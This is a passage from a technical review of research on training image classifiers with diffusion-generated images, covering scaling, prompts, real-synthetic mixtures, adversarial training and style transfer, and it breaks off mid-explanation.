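They suspect the later slowdown occurred because the ViT-B was too small to learn more. A larger network, ViT-L, did continue the trend up to 8 million images. Singh and colleagues suggest instead that larger sets may become less diverse, so the network overfits. Adding images also does little for classes the generator gets wrong, such as tiger cats and vine snakes. For a few classes, such as bighorn sheep, generated images were better training data than the same number of photographs.

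If many generated images are redundant, choosing them more carefully should help. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, let the classifier influence the generator. They train it on an initial set until its accuracy on a small set of real validation images stops rising. Then they generate new images that the current classifier finds difficult, add them to the training set and continue. To make a difficult image, they change the denoiser's noise estimate at each step:

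$$\tilde{\epsilon}(x_t, y) = \epsilon(x_t, y) + \omega\,\nabla_{x_t} H\bigl(f(\hat{x}_0)\bigr)$$

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, y is the class and x̂₀ is a rough estimate of the finished image. H is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities f, and it is high when they are spread evenly across the classes. The added term steers the image towards versions that raise this entropy, and ω sets how strongly. At ω = 0, the generator works as usual.

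On ImageNet, this method gave higher accuracy than training on a fixed set of 13 million generated images, while using about a tenth as many. On renditions and sketches, it also outperformed training on photographs. The plateau therefore seems to reflect how people choose generated images as well as the size of the network. The method needs some labelled photographs, but only to decide when to generate more images.

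### Test sets far from ImageNet

Generated images beat photographs most clearly on renditions and sketches. In the table above, training on a million template images gave 52.9% accuracy on the renditions of ImageNet-R, while training on 1.3 million photographs gave 42.2%.

The template list makes this result less surprising. The templates request paintings, cartoons and sketches, so the generated training images include renditions, which are mostly absent from ImageNet. Bansal and Grover make the same point about their own results. They measured the distance between datasets and found that their template images were closer to ImageNet-R and the sketches than real ImageNet photographs were.

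Templates cannot be the whole explanation, because a model trained on a million images generated from class names alone reached 41.0% on renditions, about the same as the 40.3% from a million photographs. The class-name model was far less accurate on ordinary photographs, so its accuracy fell much less when the test images changed to renditions. Perhaps Stable Diffusion generates some non-photographic pictures even when the prompt doesn't specify them.

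The advantage does not extend to ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs, where every synthetic-only model in the table scored below the one trained on photographs. The model that used caption prompts came closest. Caption prompts helped most on photographs, while template prompts helped most on renditions, sketches and corrupted images. Both patterns are consistent with the idea that a classifier does best on the kind of image its prompts described.

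### Image-text training

Image-text models gained more from additional generated images. In the CLIP experiments by Fan and colleagues, the power law held up to about 64 million image-caption pairs. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet kept rising beyond that size, from 48.0% to 55.7% with 371 million pairs. They describe the gap in scaling between generated and real images as smaller than in supervised training.

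The absolute gap still widened. With 2 million pairs, the models trained on generated and original images performed almost equally, at 10.7% and 10.6%. With 371 million pairs, the model trained on original images was 11 percentage points ahead.

Adding more generated pairs also did little for robustness. Singh and colleagues found that going from 64 million to 371 million pairs raised the share of accuracy kept on ImageNet-C by only 2 points with generated images, compared with 8 points with original ones. Under FGSM, the share rose only with original images. This suggests that the fragility is not just due to having too few images.

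### The guidance scale limits what more images can do

Fan and colleagues found that a larger training set cannot make up for the variety lost at a high guidance scale. With class names as prompts and Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale of 7.5, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose only from 25.2% with 1 million images to 26.9% with 64 million. Training on 250,000 images generated at a scale of 2 gave 28.7%.

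The best guidance scale also depends on the prompt. It was 1.5 for class names and 2 for both captions and the full set of templates, probably because varied prompts make the images more varied, so less of the variety has to come from random sampling. Better prompts also reduced the harm from a poorly chosen scale. At a scale of 7.5, captions gave 40.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while class names gave 31.2%.

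The best guidance scale differs between generators. With captions as prompts, a scale of 1.5 worked best for Google's Imagen, giving 61.5% accuracy, while 0.3 worked best for Muse, another Google model. These comparisons cover only clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues did not vary the guidance scale, so its effect on corruption robustness is unknown.

### Newer generators need more detailed prompts

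Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated the comparison of prompts in 2026 with generators released up to August 2025. For the captions, they had the language model GPT-4.1-nano describe each of their 100,000 real training photographs in two or three sentences, covering the foreground, background and all visible objects. The class name came first, as in the earlier studies.

Using detailed captions instead of class names as prompts raised the classifiers' accuracy on real photographs. The gain was largest for generators that had done badly with class names, which were mostly newer. Coverage rose and density fell, so the generated images were spread more widely over the range of real photographs. The study's introduction reports the opposite changes in coverage and density, but its measurements and later discussion support the changes described here.

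A newer generator may follow a short prompt exactly and fill in the rest of the image with the same attractive defaults each time. A detailed caption leaves less to fill in. This would explain why generators that followed prompts better were worse with class names but improved so much with captions.

The captions also have to differ from one another. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used 100 captions per class instead of 500 and generated five images from each, accuracy grew more slowly with the number of images. The slowdown was larger for generators that depended on captions, such as Qwen-Image and Flux-schnell. With these generators, new random noise evidently adds less variety than new captions.

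Captions hardly improved texture and fine detail, even though they described the photographs the images were supposed to replace. If faulty fine detail makes synthetic-only models fragile to noise and compression, better captions are unlikely to fix that fragility. The results of Singh and colleagues also suggest this, since captions raised the ViT-B's clean accuracy by nine points but raised the share of that accuracy it kept on corrupted images by only two.

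## Experiments on the recipe: mixing real and generated images

Besides improving the prompts, a developer who has some photographs can add them to the generated training images. The resulting classifier is no longer synthetic-only, but comparing it with classifiers trained on only photographs or only generated images gives some idea of what generated images lack and what they can add.

### Image-text models trained on both

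Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP models on both the original and the generated images for their web captions. Singh and colleagues ran their robustness tests on these mixed models at four sizes. The table sets the smallest and the largest beside the models trained on one kind of image, with the background gap in percentage points:

| Measure | 64M, original | 64M, generated | 64M, both | 371M, original | 371M, generated | 371M, both |
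|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 55% | 47% | 56% | 66% | 55% | 66% |
| Share of accuracy kept, ImageNet-C | 44% | 29% | 46% | 52% | 31% | 52% |
| Share of accuracy kept, FGSM | 9% | 5% | 9% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Shape bias | 51% | 54% | 54% | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| Context score CB₂ | 52% | 58% | 61% | 61% | 54% | 61% |
| BG-Gap | 7.3 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
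| FPR@95 on SUN397 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

With 371 million captions, the mixed model keeps the same share of its accuracy under corruptions and attacks as the model trained on original images. At the three smaller sizes, it is at most two points ahead. Mixing therefore makes a model only about as robust to noise as training on photographs does. That robustness is low, since the mixed model correctly classifies only about 34% of the corrupted images and 8% of the attacked ones.

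Singh and colleagues also write that training on generated images alone makes CLIP more robust than training on real ones. Their results support this for shape bias, the background gap and the detection of unfamiliar images, but not for calibration, corruptions or attacks.

Mixing most clearly helps calibration. The mixed models have a lower ECE than either of the others at all four sizes. Higher accuracy can't explain this at the largest size, where the mixed model and the one trained on original images are equally accurate. Perhaps training on two different images for each caption makes memorisation harder, which would leave the network less overconfident, but nobody has tested this. The gain in shape bias is less consistent, at 8 points with 371 million captions and zero with 128 million.

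Fan and colleagues do not specify a mixing ratio. They measure the size of a training set by its number of captions, and at each step their program randomly picks either the original or the generated image for a caption. If both are equally likely, half of the images shown in training are generated, and each original image appears about 16 times over the 32 passes through the captions, so almost none is left out. Singh and colleagues describe the mixture differently, as a random subset of real and generated images with a fixed total size.

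The mixed model thus learns from the same 371 million original images as the model trained only on real images, plus an equal number of generated ones, in the same number of training steps. Its robustness suggests that generated images can replace repeated views of the same photographs without making the model less robust. This result does not show that half as many photographs would be enough.

Mixing helps more when captions are scarce. Fan and colleagues also measured zero-shot accuracy on 15 other datasets, with these averages:

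| Captions | Original images | Generated images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.9% | 7.9% | 16.5% |
| 2 million | 17.6% | 12.9% | 25.7% |
| 4 million | 31.4% | 21.0% | 36.9% |
| 8 million | 41.5% | 27.4% | 45.6% |
| 16 million | 49.8% | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| 128 million | 62.3% | 42.9% | 63.4% |
| 371 million | 65.7% | 48.8% | 66.1% |

The gain from mixing real and generated images shrinks from 8.1 points with 2 million captions to 0.4 points with 371 million. With 371 million captions, the mixed model is ahead on only 6 of the 15 datasets. It gains about 7 points on textures and 8 on one set of satellite images, but loses 5 on flowers.

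Training on twice as many real pairs works even better than mixing real and generated images. For example, the mixed model with 4 million captions reaches 36.9%, while the model trained on 8 million real pairs reaches 41.5%. The larger set also takes twice as many training steps, which somewhat favours the real pairs.

### ImageNet classifiers trained on both

*Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) is the main early study of mixtures in supervised training. Bansal and Grover trained five convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet-V2) on three training sets: the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, 1.3 million images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the 80 CLIP templates, and the two combined.

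They were mainly interested in natural distribution shifts, where the test images differ in kind from the training images but haven't been artificially damaged. They tested on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (renditions), ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs), and ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and angles).

Averaged over the five networks, training on both real and generated images gave the same accuracy on ImageNet as training on photographs alone. It raised accuracy by about 15 points on sketches and renditions, about one point on ObjectNet and almost nothing on ImageNet-V2. Training on generated images alone gave only about 30% accuracy on ImageNet.

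The results for the ResNeXt-50 include a second generator, which Bansal and Grover fine-tuned on the ImageNet photographs:

| Training images | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.4% | 25.0% | 42.2% | 68.5% | 40.6% |
| Generated | 32.4% | 21.6% | 37.4% | 26.2% | 19.4% |
| Generated, fine-tuned generator | 38.1% | 9.4% | 18.4% | 28.0% | 16.7% |
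| Photographs and generated | 78.4% | 40.1% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
| Photographs and generated, fine-tuned generator | 78.0% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 66.0% | 37.5% |

For this network, adding generated images slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the two test sets of ordinary photographs. It improved accuracy only on drawings and other renditions.

The combined set has 2.6 million images, and training ran for 40 passes over the data, so the network also took about twice as many steps. Another experiment removes this advantage by keeping the total at 1.3 million and replacing photographs with generated images. As the share of generated images grew, the ResNeXt-50's average accuracy on the four shifted test sets rose at first, then fell by 15 points between 75% and 100%. Keeping one-quarter photographs thus avoided most of the loss. The average may hide losses on ImageNet-V2 and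 ObjectNet, because accuracy on sketches and renditions has much more room to improve.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, which was misleading for weak models on ImageNet-C, is meant to separate gains on shifted images from gains in accuracy overall:

$$\text{ER}(f) = A_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(A_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\bigr)$$

A is the accuracy of classifier f on each test set, and β is the accuracy predicted from a straight line fitted to the results of many ordinary classifiers.

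Suppose ordinary classifiers with 70% accuracy on ImageNet score 20% on sketches, and those with 80% score 28%. On a straight line between these points, a classifier with 75% on ImageNet would score 24% on sketches. If a new classifier with 75% on ImageNet scores 35% on sketches, its effective robustness is the difference, 11 points.

Bansal and Grover found these averages over the five networks:

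| Training images | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 37.8 | 45.3 | 9.1 | 49.9 | 35.6 |
| Photographs and generated | 14.9 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

A model trained on the mixture has about the same ImageNet accuracy as one trained on photographs alone, so its effective robustness is nearly equal to its gain in accuracy under distribution shift.

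The much higher scores of classifiers trained on generated images alone are harder to interpret. In the invented example, a classifier with 30% accuracy on ImageNet is far less accurate than the classifiers used to fit the line, and the line predicts minus 12% for it on sketches. If it gets 20% of the sketches right, its effective robustness is 32 points. An ordinary classifier with 80% on ImageNet gets more sketches right, 28%, but its effective robustness is zero.

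As on ImageNet-C, the study's accuracy predictions for generated images seem to be mostly negative. On ObjectNet, for example, the average score is 49.9, but the ResNeXt-50 classified only 19.4% of the pictures correctly, which implies a predicted accuracy of about minus 30%. Only the ImageNet-V2 score, by far the smallest at 9.1, comes from a plausible prediction.

A fairer test compares a synthetic-only model with a real-data model that is equally weak. The ViT-B networks trained by Fan and colleagues allow this:

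| Training images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 photographs | 45.1% | 3.6% | 19.6% | 10.2% |
| 64 million generated from class names | 46.0% | 9.4% | 52.5% | 32.4% |

The two networks are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so they can be compared without extrapolation. The synthetic-only model is 33 points ahead on renditions, 22 on sketches and 6 on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. Its advantage on renditions and sketches is therefore probably real, although the effective robustness scores exaggerate it. Part of its lead may be due to training on 256 times as many images.

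### Where the gains on sketches come from

The distances that Bansal and Grover measured between datasets match the pattern of gains. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images in the feature space of a pretrained network and is lower for more similar sets:

| Training images | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 248 | 225 | 179 | 224 |
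| Generated | 210 | 190 | 223 | 255 |

Training on the mixture improved results a lot on the two test sets that were closer to the generated images than to the photographs, and little or not at all on the other two. This again suggests that the gains came from the templates that specify sketches and paintings.

In the 100-class experiments on prompts, Bansal and Grover also tested other ways to extend the set of photographs. PixMix blends photographs with fractals and similar pictures. DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through image-processing networks whose weights have been altered. The table also includes a diffusion model trained on ImageNet alone:

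| Added to the photographs | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7% | 28.4% | 49.8% | 42.3% |
| PixMix | 85.3% | 32.7% | 56.6% | 43.9% |
| DeepAugment | 86.7% | 45.2% | 67.2% | 44.9% |
| Images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 86.7% | 27.9% | 55.0% | 46.1% |
| Images from Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 86.8% | 48.4% | 71.2% | 47.5% |

Adding images from the generator trained only on ImageNet did not improve accuracy on sketches. Stable Diffusion images helped because that model was trained on a much wider range of web images and could produce other styles when prompted. But DeepAugment, which doesn't use a text-to-image generator, came within about four points of Stable Diffusion on every test set. The differences on renditions and ObjectNet are less certain than they look, because those test sets share only 19 and 13 classes with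 the 100 used here.

A generator that imitates the available photographs more closely adds less to them. Fine-tuning the generator on ImageNet made its pictures more like ImageNet photographs. This raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated pictures from 32.4% to 38.1%, but more than halved its accuracy on sketches and renditions. When Bansal and Grover added the fine-tuned generator's pictures to photographs, accuracy on sketches rose by only 3 points, compared with 15 for the original generator's pictures. (Their text gives 56.2% for the fine-tuned mixture on sketches, but their table gives 28.2%. The 56.2% is the original generator's result on renditions.)

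Using photographs to steer the generator, without fine-tuning it, had mixed results. Pictures generated only from a photograph's CLIP features raised accuracy on sketches to just 32.2%. People judged that 54% of these pictures showed the intended class, compared with 86% of those generated from class labels. Generating pictures from both a photograph and its label worked about as well on average as using the 80 templates.

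A newer benchmark, *CNS-Bench* (2025), also found that mixing can help with shifted images. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on equal parts generated images and ImageNet photographs did better than the original network on a shifted set of real images, without doing significantly worse on ImageNet.

On artificially corrupted images, however, training on the mixture was only slightly better than training on photographs alone, even though the mixture had twice as many images. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, accuracy was 3.3% with generated images alone, 20.5% with photographs alone and 21.75% with the mixture. This agrees with the CLIP results.

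### How many photographs does a mixture need?

Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025), in *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, varied the share of photographs from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points while keeping the training set the same size. They compared simple mixing, which shuffles all the images together, with sequential training, which uses the synthetic images first and then the photographs.

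They trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer on three pairs of real and synthetic datasets, repeating each setup ten times for a total of 1,800 networks. Only one pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAKE, includes images from a diffusion model. CIFAKE contains 60,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated to imitate the photographs in CIFAR-10. The other synthetic images are hand drawings and computer renderings of Lego bricks.

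Every increase in the share of photographs improved accuracy, and the first 10% helped most. Sequential training beat simple mixing in 69 of 81 combinations of dataset, network and ratio. (The paper's conclusion gives the total as 89, but three datasets, three networks and nine mixed ratios make 81.) Its advantage grew with the share of synthetic images. With 90% CIFAKE images, the transformer was roughly twice as accurate after sequential training as after simple mixing. The main exception was the convolutional network trained on hand drawings, which did better with simple mixing.

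These networks were deliberately basic, without data augmentation or tuning. Those trained only on CIFAKE reached 13% to 14% accuracy on photographs, where guessing gives 10%, while those trained only on photographs reached 51% to 64%. Better networks might need a different share of photographs in their training data. Wachter and colleagues also measured only clean accuracy, so their results don't directly show how robust the networks are to noise or attacks.

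Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, used the same CIFAKE images to estimate how much real data is enough. They fine-tuned a ResNet50, a MobileNetV2 (a small network for phones) and a vision transformer, all pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so none of their classifiers was trained only on synthetic images. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of a class's images that the network finds) and precision (the share of images given that label that belong to the class).

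Replacing 10% of the generated images with photographs substantially improved the results, especially for frogs, which had been the worst class. Networks trained on 30% to 40% photographs did about as well as those trained on photographs alone.

Paxton and colleagues also tried sequential training, fine-tuning the networks trained on CIFAKE with a tenth of the photographs. Averaging their scores over the ten classes gives:

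| Training | F1, MobileNetV2 | F1, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAKE only | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Then 10 passes over 10% of the photographs | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Then 150 passes over 10% of the photographs | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| All photographs | 0.81 | 0.95 |

A small set of photographs closed most of the gap almost at once, and more training on the same photographs added little.

The estimate of 30% to 40% applies only to these generated images. Networks trained on the same study's second set, which came from EDM, another diffusion model, apparently adapted to CIFAR-10, did nearly as well as those trained on photographs. The necessary share also seems to differ between classes. In CIFAKE, the classes with the largest losses tended to be those whose pictures differed most from photographs in feature space and in the spread of their brightness values.

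Neither study reports how well a network does when trained on only the photographs in the mixture. A third of CIFAR-10's training set is more than 16,000 photographs, which may be enough for a pretrained network to do well without any generated images. The results therefore show how many photographs make up for poor generated images, but not whether the generated images helped.

Replacing generated images with photographs in only the weakest class can lower a classifier's overall performance. Paxton and colleagues did this for frogs and left the other nine classes generated. The ResNet50 then found nearly all the real frogs, with recall up by 0.92, but its precision for frogs fell by 0.52. Its recall fell for every other class, and the average F1 score dropped by 0.05. The researchers describe this as a disturbed balance between the classes.

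A more specific explanation is that the network learned a shortcut. The only photographs in its training set were of frogs, so looking like a photograph predicted the frog label. The reverse could happen when someone uses generated images to fill out a single rare class, because the network could then recognize that class by the generator's fingerprint.

### Photographs from the generator's own training set

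A developer could retrieve suitable photographs from the generator's training data instead of generating images. Geng and colleagues argue that generated images should be compared with these photographs, because a generator's output cannot contain more information about the world than its training images. They searched for captions containing a class name, or for images and captions that CLIP scored as similar to it. They kept the 30% that best matched their labels from both the retrieved and the generated images.

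Fine-tuning a CLIP model on retrieved photographs matched or beat fine-tuning it on the same number of generated images on all five tasks tested: ImageNet classes, textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. Generated images sometimes made the model worse. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, adding more of them steadily lowered zero-shot accuracy.

Aircraft classification was the only task on which larger generated sets kept helping. Even there, it took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved photographs. That comparison used a final layer fitted on real labelled photographs. Without such a layer, the model fine-tuned on the 15,000 photographs classified 39.5% of aircraft correctly, while the one fine-tuned on the 500,000 generated images classified only 28.9% correctly.

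Geng and colleagues then added generated aircraft to all 139,000 retrieved ones. The mixture gave better results than generated images alone but clearly worse results than the retrieved photographs alone. In the ImageNet experiments of Bansal and Grover, by contrast, adding generated images barely reduced performance. The difference may be due to the classes. Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong engines, so many of the added aircraft in effect have the wrong label, while a small error in an image of a goldfish, such as slightly wrong fins, doesn't make its label wrong.

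Retrieval may have less of an advantage when photographs are already plentiful. In earlier work cited by Geng and colleagues, Max Burg and colleagues found that retrieved images worked better than generated ones when added to a small set of photographs, but that the two worked equally well when added to all of ImageNet. Retrieval also requires access to the generator's training set. In 2024, the early versions of Stable Diffusion were the only modern text-to-image generators whose training set was public.

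### Is there a best ratio?

None of these studies finds a ratio of real to generated images that holds across tasks, and they do not all define the ratio the same way. Wachter and colleagues and Paxton and colleagues kept the total number of training images fixed, so every generated image replaced a photograph. With a fixed total, photographs alone usually work best if the test images resemble them. In Bansal and Grover's fixed-size experiment, replacing photographs with generated images helped because most of the test images did not resemble ImageNet.

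Adding more generated images to a fixed number of photographs often helps. In experiments with 100 classes, Bansal and Grover combined 25%, 50% or 100% of the photographs with sets of generated images 0.5, 1 or 2 times the size of the full photograph set. More images of either kind improved accuracy on the shifted test sets. But the aircraft results show that adding generated images can also do harm.

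*Beyond Real Data* (2025) added 250 to 4,500 generated images to 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and found that the effect on accuracy depended on the quality of the generated images. It also analyzes the best ratio of real to generated images theoretically. In *ML-based approach to classification and generation of structured light propagation* (2026), a laboratory study of light beams, adding generated images to 25 real ones per class improved the classifier, but 75 real images per class were better.

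Some papers recommend a specific ratio of real to synthetic images. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) reports the highest accuracy with 60 to 80 real images for every 100 synthetic ones, though its synthetic images may not come from a diffusion model. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of object detection, treats an equal mix as standard practice. Its dataset has ten generated images for each real one, but it samples the two kinds with equal probability, so half the images used in training are real. This is a sensible default when generated images greatly outnumber real ones, because it stops them from dominating the training, but it is not evidence that half is the best share.

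The best ratio of real to generated images for robustness to noise and attacks is unknown. Singh and colleagues tested only one way of mixing, Bansal and Grover's ImageNet-C results cover only equal numbers of each, and the studies that tried many ratios measured accuracy or F1 on clean images. Mixtures may also behave differently under other training methods. For example, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) apply style transfer to generated images in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*.

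## Experiments on the training method: adversarial training and style transfer

In the 2024 benchmark, all four models trained only on generated images fell to between 1% and 6% accuracy when a PGD attack could change each colour value by just 1/255. Yet by December 2025, according to Siedel and colleagues, all the top models for adversarial robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used generated images in training. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, such models classify more than 70% of attacked images correctly, even when the attacker can change each value by 8/255. Their training method differs from that of the benchmark's models, but so do their image size and the data their generators learned from.

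### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers a classifier's average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers its loss on the most damaging nearby version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x + \delta), y\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Here x is an image with label y, f is the classifier with weights θ, L is the loss and δ is a change to the image of at most ε in any colour value. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, usually with ten steps of PGD, and starts afresh for every batch because the weights change. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Suppose a network gives a cat picture a 90% probability of being a cat, and an attack can lower this to 40%. Ordinary training uses the loss at 90%, which is 0.11,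 while adversarial training uses the loss at 40%, which is 0.92.

Most of the studies below use a variant called TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty:

$$\text{CE}\bigl(f_\theta(x), y\bigr) + \beta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \text{KL}\bigl(f_\theta(x) \,\Vert\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far an attack can shift the network's probabilities, and β sets how heavily this shift is weighted relative to clean accuracy.

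### Why it needs more images

An adversarially trained network must classify an image correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. It can memorise the altered versions of 50,000 training photographs and still fail on altered versions of new ones. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites theoretical work in which the number of images needed grows polynomially with the number of input values.

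The effect is easy to see in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a wide convolutional network, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs and varying numbers of generated images. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a limit of 8/255:

| Generated images added | Accuracy under attack, best point in training | Accuracy under attack, end of training |
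|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, accuracy on attacked test images fell by nine points after its peak, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. This problem, called robust overfitting, practically disappeared with 500,000 or more generated images. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the gain came from more varied images rather than from longer training. Beyond a million images, this network improved little, probably because it was too small to benefit from more.

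### CIFAR-10 from 2021 to 2024

Before 2021, the usual source of extra training data was 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that its makers later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. The best network at the time reached 65.87% accuracy under attack with extra photographs and 57.14% without them.

Gowal and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with images from DDPM, an early diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. An ordinary classifier supplied the labels. A network of the same design reached 63.58% with a million generated images and 66.10% with 100 million. The extra photographs were still somewhat better than a million generated images, but 100 million were enough to match them.

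Gowal and colleagues argue that generated images help adversarial training by filling in gaps between the photographs the generator learned from. They took 10,000 images from DDPM and found each one's nearest neighbour among training photographs, test photographs and other generated images. About 29% were closest to a training photograph and 29% to a test photograph, so the images were not just copies of the training set. By contrast, 90% of images made by blending pairs of training photographs were closest to a training photograph, and such blending hardly helps adversarial training.

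Later work mainly used better generators and more images. Wang and colleagues switched to EDM, a newer diffusion model, and reached 70.69%. They describe this result as "using only generated data", by which they mean that they added no photographs from outside CIFAR-10. A fifth of the images in each batch were still original CIFAR-10 photographs.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% with 300 million generated images:

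| Study | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier network without extra images | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | – | 74% |

Adding more images will not make the classifiers fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their results, and in these, accuracy on attacked images levels off at about 90%, even if the generator's images match real ones perfectly. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack changes the tiny picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind current in 2024.

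### Training without any photographs

Both earlier studies also trained networks on generated images alone. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 only on DDPM images, and it scored 58.43% under attack. The same network scored 54.44% when trained only on the 50,000 photographs and 60.73% when trained on the best mixture. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training on a million EDM images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 photographs, and that using batches with 30% photographs worked better still.

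These models are synthetic-only in the sense that all their training images came from a generator. However, in both studies the researchers used 1,024 photographs to choose the best checkpoint, and the classifier that labelled the DDPM images was trained on photographs. Its labels did not have to be very accurate, since mixed training still gave 58.15% with a labeller that was only 74% accurate.

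The synthetic-only networks also had about 20 times as many training images as the networks trained on photographs. The results therefore show that a large generated set can be better than a much smaller real one, not that a generated image is as useful as a photograph.

The choice of generator mattered a great deal. Training only on images from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, gave 43.34% accuracy under attack on photographs, but about 95% on new BigGAN images. For DDPM, the two figures were only six points apart. BigGAN's pictures were probably so alike that the network could learn to classify them robustly with rules that failed on photographs. Networks trained on images from the newest text-to-image generators show the same pattern in clean accuracy.

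### The diffusion model's internal features

A diffusion model must recognise what is in a noisy picture to remove the noise, so its internal activations describe the content in a way that small disturbances do not easily change. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used these activations, called diffusion features, as a second source of guidance during adversarial training.

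For each training image, they add a little noise to the clean version, pass it through a frozen diffusion model and record the features from the middle of that network. The classifier meanwhile processes the attacked version of the same image. A small extra network g translates the classifier's features h into the diffusion model's feature space, and training rewards similarity between the two:

$$L = L_{\text{adversarial}} - \lambda \, \text{sim}\bigl(g(h_{\text{attacked}}),\, h_{\text{diffusion}}\bigr)$$

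The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and λ is 1.2. After training, the classifier works without the diffusion model, so classifying an image takes no longer than before.

The table compares adversarial training on generated and real images with and without this addition. The attack limit is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset and network | Clean, without | Clean, with | Under attack, without | Under attack, with |
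|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 68.53% | 69.95% | 36.52% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 74.40% | 76.30% | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 74.67% | 76.86% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

The gains are consistent but small. The CIFAR-10 result is still below the 74% from 2024, though it was achieved with only a sixth as many generated images. Training took about 4% longer on the CIFAR datasets and 13% longer on ImageNet.

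Generated images contributed more to robustness than diffusion features did. On ImageNet, adding four million generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under attack from 49.40% to 54.34%, while adding only the features raised it to 51.77%. For ViT-B/16, the images added 3.3 points and the features 1.3.

The choice of pretrained network for guidance matters. When Huang and colleagues used features from DINOv3, MAE or CLIP instead, training collapsed within a few passes over the data. They also trained the diffusion model's encoder as an ordinary classifier of noisy images. Guidance from this encoder lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 63.35% to 62.62%, while guidance from diffusion features raised it to 64.09%. Learning to generate images therefore seems to matter, not just exposure to noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had not been adapted to CIFAR-10, also improved accuracy under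 this attack, but only by about a quarter of a point.

### Style transfer on generated images

Adversarial training prepares a network for deliberate attacks. To prepare one for ordinary damage such as noise and blur, Siedel and colleagues combined generated images with neural style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. They reasoned that generated objects have good shapes but flawed textures, and that replacing those textures with arbitrary ones from paintings would keep the network from learning the flaws.

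They used a fast method called adaptive instance normalisation. An encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, turns a picture into many grids of numbers, or channels, each of which responds to a certain visual pattern. The average and spread of each channel largely capture the picture's style, while the positions of high and low values capture its layout. For a training picture with features c and a painting with features s, the method computes

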